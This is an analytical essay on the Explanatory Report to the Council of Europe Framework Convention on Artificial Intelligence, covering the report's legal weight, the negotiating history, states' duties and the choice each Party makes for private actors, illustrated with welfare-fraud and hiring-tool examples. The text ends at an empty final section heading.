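# The Explanatory Report to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS 225)

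## What the Explanatory Report is and what legal weight it has

The Explanatory Report is the official commentary on the Framework Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence and its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) published the two together, with the treaty as number 225 in its treaty series. The negotiators, who call themselves the Drafters, go through the treaty article by article in 170 numbered paragraphs and explain what they meant. The report is not legally binding, unlike the treaty, which will bind the states that ratify it once it is in force. The report still matters a good deal because many of the treaty's articles consist of one or two broad sentences and the states have kept most other records of the negotiation secret.

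The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU members belong to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces. Governments make the Council's decisions in the Committee of Ministers, where foreign ministers meet once a year and their Deputies handle regular business. A Parliamentary Assembly of national parliamentarians gives opinions and makes recommendations.

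The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its aim under Article 1 is to ensure that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems, from planning and design to retirement, are fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A state that has signed is a Signatory, and becomes a Party, bound by the treaty, only after it has ratified and the treaty has entered into force. The European Union can join on the same terms.

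The treaty has 36 articles in eight chapters. Chapter I states the treaty's aim, defines an AI system and sets the scope, including the exemptions for national security, defence and research. Chapter II contains two general duties, one on human rights and one on democratic processes and the rule of law. Chapter III adds principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Chapter IV deals with remedies for human rights violations, and Chapter V with assessing and reducing risks. Chapter VI covers how Parties are to implement the treaty, for instance without discrimination and with public consultation. Chapter VII creates a Conference of the Parties, where their representatives will follow up on the treaty, and requires each Party to have a domestic oversight body. Chapter VIII contains the final clauses on signature, amendment and withdrawal.

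### How states wrote the treaty

The work began in May 2019, when the Committee of Ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. That September it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which published the study in December 2020. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, CAHAI described a choice between an ordinary convention, which would impose fairly concrete obligations and give rights to people and companies, and a framework convention, which would state core principles and leave each state considerable discretion in applying them. CAHAI saw advantages in a framework convention because detailed obligations might be premature, rigid rules could obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to commit to a looser treaty.

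CAHAI finished in December 2021 with a paper on the possible elements of such a framework. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text in ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part as observers: the United States, Canada, five Latin American countries (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See (paragraph 3 of the report). The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 civil society and industry representatives also had observer status (paragraph 4). Only the member states could vote, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

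Four drafts became public along the way.

| Draft | Made public | Stage of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft | June 2022 | Before the first reading |
| Revised Zero Draft | February 2023 | The Chair's text, as the starting point for negotiation |
| Consolidated Working Draft | July 2023 | After the first reading, with provisionally agreed provisions and new proposals from the Chair |
| Draft Framework Convention | December 2023 | After the second reading, as the basis for the third and last |

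The negotiators made the main changes in the July 2023 text, where they removed the direct regulation of companies and several specific rights for individuals. The drafts do not show who wanted these provisions removed, because the negotiators settled contentious points in closed, informal drafting sessions. When some delegations' positions leaked, the CAI's Chair, Thomas Schneider, called the breaches unacceptable and argued that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. In April 2025 the CAI's secretariat told Stoyanova that the preparatory works, including states' positions, were still closed to the public. The main exception is a compilation of some states' comments on the Zero Draft, which the civil liberties group StateWatch has put online.

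This secrecy makes one dispute about the treaty's origins hard to settle. In paragraph 4, the Drafters describe the 68 observers as "participating in the negotiations together with States". But civil society groups complained that the involvement of states such as the US had weakened the safeguards and led to the groups' exclusion from the drafting. Stoyanova records the complaint but finds it difficult to document any single state's influence.

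### Why there is an explanatory report at all

The Council of Europe began publishing explanatory reports after a disagreement over the secrecy of drafting documents. In January 1965 the Parliamentary Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers to publish the preparatory works of Council of Europe conventions. The ministers refused because the experts' working documents were confidential. In their reply that October, they offered instead to publish a report that would help people apply a convention "without revealing the attitudes of the various experts". Since then, the committee of experts that drafts a convention has also written its explanatory report. For the Framework Convention, that committee was the CAI.

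The Explanatory Report records the Drafters' intentions but leaves out their disagreements. It presents the Drafters as one body, which "wished to emphasise" this or "considered" that, so a reader cannot tell whether a given sentence had everyone's full support or was included to win somebody's consent. Paragraphs 7 and 8 give some evidence of the setting by listing the texts the Drafters took into account or drew inspiration from, among them the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

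### What weight the report carries

In opening paragraph II of the Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe states that the report "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty, "although it may facilitate the understanding" of its provisions. A Party therefore does not breach the treaty merely by departing from the report.

The disclaimer is missing from the version that went to the ministers on 17 May 2024, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), which starts directly with paragraph 1. That version also has a blank where the date of the EU's AI Act should be, and the published one fills it in, so someone was still editing the document after the ministers had dealt with it. Who added the disclaimer matters little, though, since explanatory reports to other Council of Europe treaties are not authoritative interpretations either.

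In its decision of 17 May, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *133rd Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2024), the Committee of Ministers "adopted" the Framework Convention but only "took note of its Explanatory Report". In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without endorsing its contents. The Council of Europe's *Minutes of the sitting held at the Palais de l'Europe* (2024) show that the decision passed without discussion. The chair asked for comments on the agenda, saw none, and declared the agenda and the decisions adopted together. Two months earlier, the Parliamentary Assembly had received the draft treaty "for opinion" and the draft report only "for information", according to the letters in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024).

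The report is still legally relevant, because interpreters of a treaty can use some non-binding documents under Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. International courts treat these rules as customary law, so they also apply to states that never ratified the Vienna Convention, such as the United States.

Article 31, the general rule, requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The article defines context as the whole text with its preamble and annexes, any agreement that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and any instrument that one or more parties made in that connection and the others accepted as related to the treaty. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the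 treaty's meaning, later practice that shows such an agreement, and other relevant rules of international law.

Article 32 covers supplementary means of interpretation, which include the preparatory work and the circumstances in which the states concluded the treaty. An interpreter may use these to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

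Stoyanova thinks the report can count as a supplementary means of interpretation, since the CAI negotiated it alongside the treaty, and also as part of the context under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention. Stoyanova does not choose between the two, and uses the report, the published drafts and the feasibility study as important sources for what the treaty's articles mean.

The choice would matter in a hard case. Article 4 of the treaty requires AI activities to be consistent with human rights obligations "as enshrined in applicable international law and in its domestic law". In paragraph 126 the Drafters add that every reference to domestic law in the treaty should count only where domestic law protects human rights better than international law does. That is a substantial gloss, and Article 4 contains no such words. If the report is context, a critic of a government that relies on weak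 domestic law can bring in paragraph 126 from the start. If it is only a supplementary means, the critic must first show that the article is unclear, or that its ordinary meaning already points the same way. (Article 21, which protects existing human rights guarantees, would help with that.)

The case for treating the report as supplementary means looks stronger than the case for treating it as context. Stoyanova writes that states negotiate and adopt the treaty and the report simultaneously, but the ministers adopted only the treaty and noted the report. The report was also still unavailable on 20 March 2024, when the finished draft treaty went to the Assembly, and followed six days later. The eleven observer states had no vote in the CAI and were not members of the Committee of Ministers, so it is hard to point to an act by which Japan or Canada, for example, accepted the report. There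 is still a decent case for context, because a state can accept that an instrument relates to a treaty without agreeing with every line of it. The CAI examined the draft treaty and the report under a single agenda item at its last negotiating meeting, as the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024) shows, and no minister objected to the report in May.

On either view, the report cannot override the treaty's clear wording, and in at least one place it seems to conflict with it. Under Article 23, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes the Conference of the Parties "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers or more than half of the Parties ask for it. In paragraph 131 of the report, the Drafters wrote that the Conference "can only be convened" at such a request, but the treaty's wording should prevail.

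### Who can interpret the treaty later

Once the treaty is in force, the Parties will be able to make specific recommendations on its interpretation and application through the Conference of the Parties (Article 23). These can include suggested interpretations of legal terms (Explanatory Report, paragraph 132). The recommendations will not be legally binding, but the Parties should take them into account in good faith, as a joint expression of their opinion. A recommendation that every Party supported might count as a later agreement on the treaty's meaning under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, and would then outrank the Explanatory Report if the two disagreed. Changing the treaty's text would require an amendment, which all Parties must accept (paragraph 153).

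The Conference has yet to decide how it will reach its recommendations. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, and paragraph 133 defines consensus as the absence of sustained objection, without a formal vote. In a statement that the Council of the European Union (2024) circulated, the European Commission undertook to seek 27 votes for the EU, one for each member state. The treaty can enter into force with five Parties. If the EU were one of them and the other four had one vote each, the EU could outvote them all, which gives them a reason to object while the rules still need consensus.

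The treaty has no court of its own. Under Article 29, Parties that disagree about its meaning must seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, which can include the Conference of the Parties. The European Court of Human Rights may still interpret the treaty indirectly. Stoyanova notes that the Court routinely uses outside sources, including other Council of Europe treaties, to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights.

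### Signatures and ratifications

All of this is still in the future, because the treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states (paragraph 158). Under Article 30, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

The European Union ratified first, on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Its ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from member states, since the EU is not one. Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify, on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe Treaty Office's entries for 5 to 9 November list no further ratifications. Three more are therefore needed, at least two of them from member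 states. Nobody had ratified the treaty by November 2025, so claims that it entered into force then cannot be right. Even if the last three ratifications came in December 2026, it could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

Signatures have come faster. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl), lists the EU, fifteen member states of the Council of Europe (including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine), and five of the eleven observer states that helped to write the treaty (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). The other six observer states, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru, have not signed. No EU member state has signed in its own name.

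## How the report reads the duties on states

Under most duties in the Framework Convention, each Party "shall adopt or maintain measures" towards some aim. Before turning to particular duties, the Explanatory Report explains that this wording leaves Parties a great deal of freedom. It says in paragraph 13 that the Drafters did not intend any provision to create new human rights or new human rights obligations. The treaty is meant to help each Party apply its existing obligations to AI.

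The treaty still contains new duties. In the same paragraph, the Drafters call the obligations in Chapters II to VI legally binding, and in paragraph 101 they refer to "specific new obligations" on remedies. People gain no new rights, but a Party has to do new work, such as documenting AI systems and assessing the risks, to make their existing rights effective.

A Party can do much of what the treaty requires with laws it already has, since adopting new measures and maintaining old ones "may be equally sufficient" (paragraph 17). Article 1 allows "legislative, administrative or other measures", and in paragraph 20 the Drafters include non-binding measures, official guidance, court decisions and industry agreements that support self-regulation. They add that appropriate administrative measures can satisfy any reference to "measures" in the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework]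 Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022) would have required each Party to act through its domestic legislation.

A Party that keeps its existing law is still meant to do so deliberately. The Drafters call it "crucial" that each Party begin by assessing the risks in a given context, including imbalances of power that could widen existing inequalities (paragraph 18). It should then decide whether its current rules are enough (paragraph 19). Article 1 does not mention this initial assessment, but it requires graduated and differentiated measures, and a Party can hardly match these to the severity and probability of harm without first looking at the risks.

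These duties apply only to software that counts as AI under Article 2, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Drafters took this wording from the OECD's revised definition of 8 November 2023, partly to keep terminology consistent between countries (paragraph 23). An earlier draft, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered algorithmic systems that use statistical or other mathematical methods to generate content or to assist or replace human decisions. In paragraph 24 the Drafters distinguish AI from simpler software that runs on rules written solely by people, but Article 2 does not make this distinction. Parties may make the definition more specific in their own law, but may not narrow it.

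If a city trains a model on past investigations to flag welfare claims for possible fraud, the treaty applies, because the model infers its own criteria and could interfere with claimants' rights. The Drafters list the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses that could lead to human rights violations (paragraph 18). The treaty probably does not apply if officials write every rule themselves, such as flagging any address with three claims.

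### Where a Party's freedom ends

Article 4 requires Parties to take measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with their human rights obligations. In paragraph 38 the Drafters describe this as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means", so a Party may choose its methods, but the outcome must conform to its international obligations. Under paragraph 41, a Party must also review its existing law and ensure that this law is sufficient and effective as AI develops, a duty Article 4 does not spell out.

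Stoyanova finds paragraph 38 confusing. If the result it refers to is the prevention of harm, the paragraph does not fit human rights law, under which harm alone never proves a breach. A breach also depends on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, whether it could have reduced that risk, and whether it was reasonable to expect it to do so. If the result is only that the state regulates in some way, the reference to a result means little. Stoyanova infers that the Drafters were unsure, or could not agree, how demanding the duty should be. A more charitable reading is that the result is conformity with existing obligations, which already contain the test of reasonableness, but paragraph 38 would then add nothing new about AI.

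The Drafters say that a Party cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for breaching international law (paragraphs 40 and 126). In paragraph 117 they apply the same idea to Article 18, on children and people with disabilities. That article mentions domestic law to account for states that have not ratified the UN conventions on these groups but have protective laws of their own (paragraph 116). So a national statute that lets a city combine any data it likes does not settle whether the city's fraud model complies with the treaty.

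Article 5, on democracy and the rule of law, is looser, because Parties need only adopt or maintain measures that "seek to" protect them. The Drafters list risks that a Party may wish to consider, such as risks to judicial independence, media pluralism or free elections (paragraph 46). Their examples of suitable measures include cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections (paragraph 47). They rule out any change to existing standards on free expression, including those on political advertising (paragraph 48).

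### What the report adds to the principles

Articles 7 to 12 set out principles, mostly in a sentence or two each. The Drafters kept them general so that Parties could apply them flexibly in changing contexts (paragraph 49), and Article 6 lets each Party implement them in a way appropriate to its legal system. Most of the concrete content is in the report's commentary.

Article 7 requires respect for human dignity and individual autonomy. The Drafters add that AI activities should not reduce people to "mere data points" or make AI systems seem human in a way that interferes with human dignity (paragraph 53). Autonomy means that people have control over the use and impact of AI in their lives (paragraph 55). As Stoyanova points out, the Drafters do not say that someone may refuse to let a public authority use AI in a decision about them.

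The report discusses transparency in much more detail. Article 8 obliges states to have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks, including for identifying AI-generated content. The Drafters explain that a system's operation should be understandable to those who build and run it and, where necessary and appropriate, to others with a stake in it (paragraph 57). Measures include recording where the data came from and how developers trained and tested the system. People affected by a consequential decision should learn how far it was automated (paragraph 58). For AI-generated content, the Drafters mention labels and watermarks, provided these are available and have proved effective (paragraph 59).

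The Explanatory Report also describes two aspects of transparency that the treaty does not name. Explainability means being able to explain why a system produced a given output, and it matters most in sensitive fields such as healthcare, immigration and criminal justice (paragraph 60). Interpretability means being able to understand how the system arrives at its outputs (paragraph 61). The city could, for example, publish a list of the factors its model considers. But the Drafters concede that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached a particular outcome, and that transparency is then a matter of degree. A Party must also balance transparency against trade secrets, privacy, national security and other interests, without altering the underlying human rights law (paragraph 62). A city that bought an opaque model could therefore cite both technical limits and the supplier's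 trade secrets, but neither would cancel a claimant's existing rights.

Oversight under Article 8 can range from ethical guidelines to audits (paragraph 63). The Drafters encourage human oversight (paragraph 65) and call whistleblower protection "one option, in some cases" (paragraph 64). The December 2023 draft of the Convention still had a separate article on whistleblowers, in square brackets.

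Article 9 requires Parties to ensure accountability for harm that AI does to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The December 2023 draft offered a choice between "adverse impacts" and the narrower "violations of human rights", and the negotiators chose "adverse impacts". However, the Explanatory Report says in paragraph 67 that this term refers principally to each Party's existing obligations, which partly narrows its meaning.

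In other respects, the Explanatory Report reads Article 9 broadly. It calls for clear lines of responsibility, so that a harmful outcome can be traced to a person or organisation (paragraph 68). Possible means include civil and criminal liability, specific duties on operators and, in the public sector, procedures for contesting decisions (paragraph 66). If the city's model wrongly flagged hundreds of families, it should be clear whether the supplier, the benefits office or the caseworker was answerable. The report says parties must also take measures aimed at making those responsible consider the risks in advance (paragraph 70), although Article 9 mentions only impacts "resulting from" AI activities.

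The Drafters tie Article 10, on equality, to existing discrimination law (paragraph 71) and list ways bias gets into AI systems (paragraph 75). Several of these are risks for the city's model. If investigators used to concentrate on one neighbourhood, their records will over-represent it. Caseworkers may trust a flag more than their own judgement. Article 10 also commits Parties to measures for "overcoming inequalities". The Drafters specify structural and historical inequalities, and write that a Party should do more than forbid treating people less favourably without good reason (paragraph 77). Where appropriate, its measures should take account of the views of those affected.

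The duty to act against inequalities grew stronger during the negotiations. The July 2023 draft only "called upon" each Party to act, but in the final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), each Party "undertakes" to do so. Yet a Party may comply by applying its existing legal framework to AI (paragraph 78), which is in tension with the ambitious aim of paragraph 77.

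The commentary on privacy and reliability adds less. The Drafters do not read Article 11 as requiring any particular regulatory measures on privacy (paragraph 81), and cite the Council of Europe's data protection treaty and the EU's data protection regulation as examples of relevant law (paragraph 83). Under Article 12, Parties are to promote reliability "as appropriate". The Drafters rely heavily on technical standards for this, which they say should come from a transparent and inclusive process (paragraph 86). They recognise that people may also need reliable information on whether developers follow the rules in practice (paragraph 88).

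### The welfare model, from risk assessment to complaint

Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout the lifecycle, with monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. A city would therefore probably need a risk assessment before it started using a model. The Drafters call for a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria" (paragraph 105) but leave most of the choices to each Party, which may set risk classes by regulation, make operators assess their own systems, or limit those assessments to certain categories (paragraph 107). The Drafters also suggest weighing how long a harm would last and whether anyone could reverse it (paragraph 108), which would matter if, for example, a family lost its income for three months. Testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of the system (paragraph 109).

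Article 16, paragraph 4 requires each Party to assess the need for a moratorium, ban or other appropriate measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but does not require it to impose a ban. Each Party decides which uses are incompatible and how to respond (paragraph 111 of the report). The Drafters think a Party should consider a ban only for an unacceptable risk, and should set up a review procedure so that it can lift the ban later (paragraph 112). The July 2023 draft of the Convention would have required Parties to put mechanisms for such measures in place.

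Suppose the model flags a claim and a caseworker stops the payments. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations. To make those remedies usable, Parties must ensure that systems that "have the potential to significantly affect human rights" are documented, and that people have enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed" by them. The Drafters explain that "significantly affect" and "substantially informed" are thresholds, so not every system or use triggers these duties. Each Party judges for itself whether an effect is significant (paragraph 101) and defines "substantially informed" consistently with human rights law (paragraph 102).

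A reluctant government could argue that a flag only starts an inquiry and that the caseworker made the decision. The claimant could answer that nobody would have looked at the case without the flag. The Drafters do not settle this. They even seem to narrow the treaty on significance. Article 14 covers systems with the *potential* for a significant effect, but in paragraph 101 they ask whether a system can be said to have one. The treaty's wording should prevail, so the city should document its model before it has harmed anyone.

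Stoyanova objects that the word "significantly" creates two tiers of harm, whereas human rights law requires remedies for minor interferences too. This is a fair criticism of the duty to provide information and of the procedural guarantees in Article 15. It applies less to the basic duty to provide remedies or the duty to let people complain to a competent authority, because the treaty's text doesn't set that threshold for either.

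Article 15 requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly impacts the enjoyment of human rights. The article does not mention human review, but the Drafters say in paragraph 103 that the guarantees should "for instance" include human oversight, with a person reviewing the decision before or after it is made. Where appropriate, reviewers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. A caseworker who clicks through two hundred flags a day and has no power to reject any of them would fall short of what the Drafters describe. Human oversight is only an example, however, so a Party could choose a different safeguard.

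A claimant may never learn that a fraud model was involved in their case. Article 15, paragraph 2 requires Parties to seek to ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system instead of a human. The Drafters think this would probably cover a chatbot on a government website, but not cases where the use of AI is obvious or where notice would defeat the purpose of using it, as in some law enforcement (paragraph 104). A claimant does not interact with a fraud model in the back office, so any notice would have to come through Article 14, which requires it only "where appropriate and applicable".

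The claimant could complain to an oversight body, a route the Drafters suggest in paragraph 100 (they cite Article 25 but evidently meant Article 26). Article 26 requires oversight mechanisms to act independently and impartially and to have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The Drafters take independence to mean sufficient distance from the relevant actors in the executive and legislature, and they accept oversight functions inside government bodies (paragraph 142). The Party could therefore use its data protection authority, or perhaps a separate unit in the welfare ministry. Stoyanova notes that the Drafters do not mention distance from private actors, such as the model's supplier.

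Other duties would affect the city less. Parties must implement the treaty without discrimination (Article 17), though the protected grounds may vary with the human rights treaties that bind each Party (paragraph 115). Article 19 concerns public consultation. The Drafters offer options from surveys to citizens' juries and leave the topics and frequency open (paragraph 121). Article 20 covers digital skills, including training for those who manage AI risks, a group in which the Drafters include judges, regulators and users of AI (paragraph 124). Article 22 allows the Party to give claimants more protection than the treaty does.

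### What the negotiators removed, and whether the rest adds anything

The claimant would have been in a stronger position under the Zero Draft. Article 7 would have given people a right of access to records of an AI system's use, a right to human review of decisions that a system made or substantially informed, a right to know that they were interacting with AI and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human. Article 6 would have required a legal basis for AI in the public sector and a prior check that its use was necessary and proportionate.

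The Zero Draft also set levels of risk. Providers and users of systems with "significant" risk would have had to take preventive measures and keep records, while "unacceptable" risk could have led to a ban. The draft would also have banned some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring for access to essential services. That ban might have applied to the city's model if it had penalised claimants for unrelated behaviour.

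According to Stoyanova, the risk levels were already gone from the Revised Zero Draft, and the right to human review was removed in July 2023. The right to know was still in the July 2023 draft, but was later softened to a duty to seek to ensure notice. These were real losses, though the rights were weaker than they sound, because domestic law would have governed their exercise and states could have restricted them for reasons as broad as the country's economic well-being. Some of the deleted content survives in the commentary, but only as non-binding suggestions. Paragraph 103 mentions human review, and paragraph 108 includes the duration and reversibility of harm, which the July 2023 draft had listed in its article on risk.

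Stoyanova argues that the remaining duties lack detail. The 2020 feasibility study found existing human rights too general to apply easily to AI and proposed specifying what they require, but Article 4 only refers back to those rights. The Drafters assume that each Party's detailed human rights regime will fill in the general principles (paragraph 51). Stoyanova doubts this because human rights law is still adapting to AI.

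In Stoyanova's view, the treaty's abstraction does not necessarily make its duties less robust than those in the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk classes. Under the Act, a system used in a sensitive area such as asylum is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares a human assessment. These exceptions are vague and open to dispute over causation and proportionality. The treaty has no such classes, so its general duties can apply to a system that falls outside the Act's high-risk rules.

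The argument shows that the Act's classes have gaps, but not that the treaty's duties are strong. The thresholds in Articles 14 and 15 raise much the same disputes again, as Stoyanova acknowledges. The comparison also omits the practices the Act prohibits. The exception would not help the city much, because a system in one of the Act's listed areas always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. The Act also binds the city and its supplier directly, while the treaty binds only the state.

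Existing human rights law can provide considerable protection without an AI treaty. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova cites the case as an example of innovative interpretation by national courts. The court objected partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. Article 14 would add to existing protection here by requiring a Party to ensure that such a system is documented and, once the thresholds are met, to give claimants enough information to contest its results.

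## Private companies and the choice each state must declare

The city in the welfare example is a public authority, so the treaty's duties cover its fraud model in full. But private companies build most AI systems and use many of them. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights*, describes the treaty's scope as its most disputed provision throughout the negotiations. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian, followed the talks for the Parliamentary Assembly and wrote its committee report on the finished draft.

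The compromise in Article 3, paragraph 1 ended the dispute. Under subparagraph (a), each Party applies the treaty to the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors acting on their behalf. Under subparagraph (b), it must address the risks from all other private actors but can choose how.

### Who counts as a public authority

The treaty does not define "public authority", but paragraph 27 of the Explanatory Report does, using a definition from a 1984 recommendation on public liability. The term covers any public-law body at any level, from supranational institutions to municipalities, and any private person "when exercising prerogatives of official authority". A company that a state empowers to issue parking fines would be an example.

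Private actors act on behalf of a public authority when the authority delegates its responsibilities to them or directs them to act (paragraph 28). The Drafters apply this to companies under contract with an authority, other private providers of public services, and public procurement. Stoyanova compares this to the general law of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for its own organs, for bodies it empowers to exercise governmental authority, and for private persons who act on its instructions or under its control.

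The match is not exact, because a firm that sells software to a ministry is part of a procurement but hardly exercises governmental authority. Stoyanova expects disputes over what "acting on behalf" means, and more generally over what counts as a public power. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states cannot escape their obligations by handing services to private bodies, but that does not determine which services are public. If the supplier of the city's fraud model built it to order, paragraph 28 seems to cover that work, but any sales of a version to banks fall under subparagraph (b).

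### What is binding and what is optional

Subparagraph (b) requires every Party to address the risks and impacts of private AI activities in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, and to specify in a declaration how it intends to do so. A Party may choose only the method. Under the Council of Europe's treaty text, it may apply "the principles and obligations set forth in Chapters II to VI" to private actors or take "other appropriate measures".

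The Explanatory Report states in paragraph 29 that addressing risks "is not merely acknowledging" them, and that a Party must adopt or maintain measures. These need not include new legislation and may be administrative or voluntary. The word "voluntary" appears in the Explanatory Report but not in the Convention. A government that relied on an industry code could cite paragraph 29, and a critic could reply that a code most companies ignored would not address the risks. Whatever method a Party chooses, it may not limit its existing international obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

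Paragraph 11 of the commentary sounds stricter than Article 3. It describes the treaty's obligations as aiming at AI activities "in both the public and private sectors" that are "in full compliance with this Framework Convention". But Article 3 lets a Party take other appropriate measures instead of applying the treaty's main chapters to companies, so here too the treaty's own wording should prevail.

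A state makes its declaration when it signs or ratifies, and may amend it at any time (paragraph 31). If a Party has not opted in, the Drafters "expect" its approach to develop as its regulation of the private sector evolves (paragraph 30). They set no deadline for this, and nothing in Article 3 stops a Party that has opted in from amending its declaration to reverse that choice.

These declarations differ from reservations, by which a state excludes or changes the effect of a treaty provision for itself. Article 34 bars all reservations except one for federal states, so no Party can opt out of subparagraph (b) entirely. Article 33 allows that reservation where the national government lacks the constitutional power to make its constituent states act (paragraphs 162 to 164). The government must still refer the relevant provisions to those states with a favourable endorsement (paragraph 165),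 and it can make the reservation only when signing or ratifying (paragraph 166). The reservation could also affect companies, because constituent states may regulate areas such as employment, as Canada's provinces mostly do.

### One hiring tool in two countries

Suppose a supermarket chain uses an AI tool to rank job applicants in two countries, both Parties to the treaty. The tool was trained on past hiring decisions and gives lower scores to people with career breaks, most of whom are women. Country A has declared that it applies Chapters II to VI to private actors, while Country B has declared that it takes other appropriate measures.

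Country A needs measures that give effect to each of those chapters, including the rules on equality and risk assessment, for companies like the chain. If the tool can significantly affect human rights, someone must document it, and a rejected applicant must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that the ranking substantially informed. Discrimination and data protection law, with some official guidance, might be enough without a separate AI law, and paragraph 17 lets a Party take account of the specific features of private-sector activity. The treaty binds only states, so the applicant cannot sue the chain under it and would have to rely on national law.

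The treaty also requires Country B to address the risk of discrimination, but it could do so through its employment law, guidance from the labour ministry and an industry code under which vendors test their tools for bias. Subparagraph (b) does not specifically require Country B to ensure that the applicant can find out how the tool ranked her, so she may never learn that she has a case there, even though she may have the same right to equal treatment in both countries.

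The difference disappears if a city in Country B hires a recruitment firm to screen applicants for municipal jobs with the same tool. The firm is then acting on a public authority's behalf, and the treaty applies in full.

Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart. A Party that opts in could legislate in terms close to the treaty's own, while the alternative seems to give it wider discretion, but under both it may use legislative, administrative or other measures. The example suggests that the main difference is what others can check. Other Parties can ask Country A what it has done about each duty on the list it accepted, whereas Country B has accepted a general aim. Job applicants could still be better protected in a country with strict employment law and no opt-in than in one that opts in and then issues a few pages of guidance.

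### How the negotiators arrived at the choice

The early drafts did not distinguish between public and private actors. The Zero Draft of June 2022 applied "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors", and the Revised Zero Draft of early 2023 kept the rule. Both also used the categories of "AI provider" and "AI user", which allowed them to regulate companies directly. Stoyanova's comparison of the drafts shows that the rule and both categories disappeared in July 2023.

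The matter was still open that winter. The December 2023 draft contained three options:

| Option | Public authorities and those acting for them | Other private actors |
|---|---|---|
| A | Treaty applies | Treaty applies equally |
| B | Treaty applies | Each Party takes "appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention" |
| C | Treaty applies, and each Party takes all appropriate measures, including legislation | Treaty applies, but each Party only takes steps to address risks "progressively" |

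Ævarsdóttir supported Option A, but some states would not accept equal coverage. The draft circulated before the last plenary meeting, in March 2024, added opt-out clauses. One clause would have let a state exclude private actors only under strict conditions, and the state would still have had to address the risks they posed. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted this because the treaty would have covered companies by default. The final text has no default, so each Party must choose one of the two methods.

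States agreed on that text in the drafting group, which was open only to potential Parties. According to Ævarsdóttir, the text reached the plenary too late for meaningful discussion. She calls the result an "à la carte" system.

Civil society groups blamed the United States. In a letter to Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, they argued that if the State Department was worried about domestic law, it should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country "to sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish". A Swiss parliamentary question, reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, refers to civil society organisations' accusation that the treaty had been watered down under American pressure, with Swiss help. Neither document records what American or Swiss delegates proposed, and Ævarsdóttir, who attended several of the plenary meetings, writes only of "some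 negotiating States". Because the drafting group's records are closed, it remains unknown which states refused equal coverage and whether any were members of the Council of Europe.

The EU had its own reasons to compromise. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) lists the EU's negotiating aims as compatibility with EU law, consistency with the AI Act, a high-quality treaty with added value, and international reach for the treaty.

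### What states have declared so far

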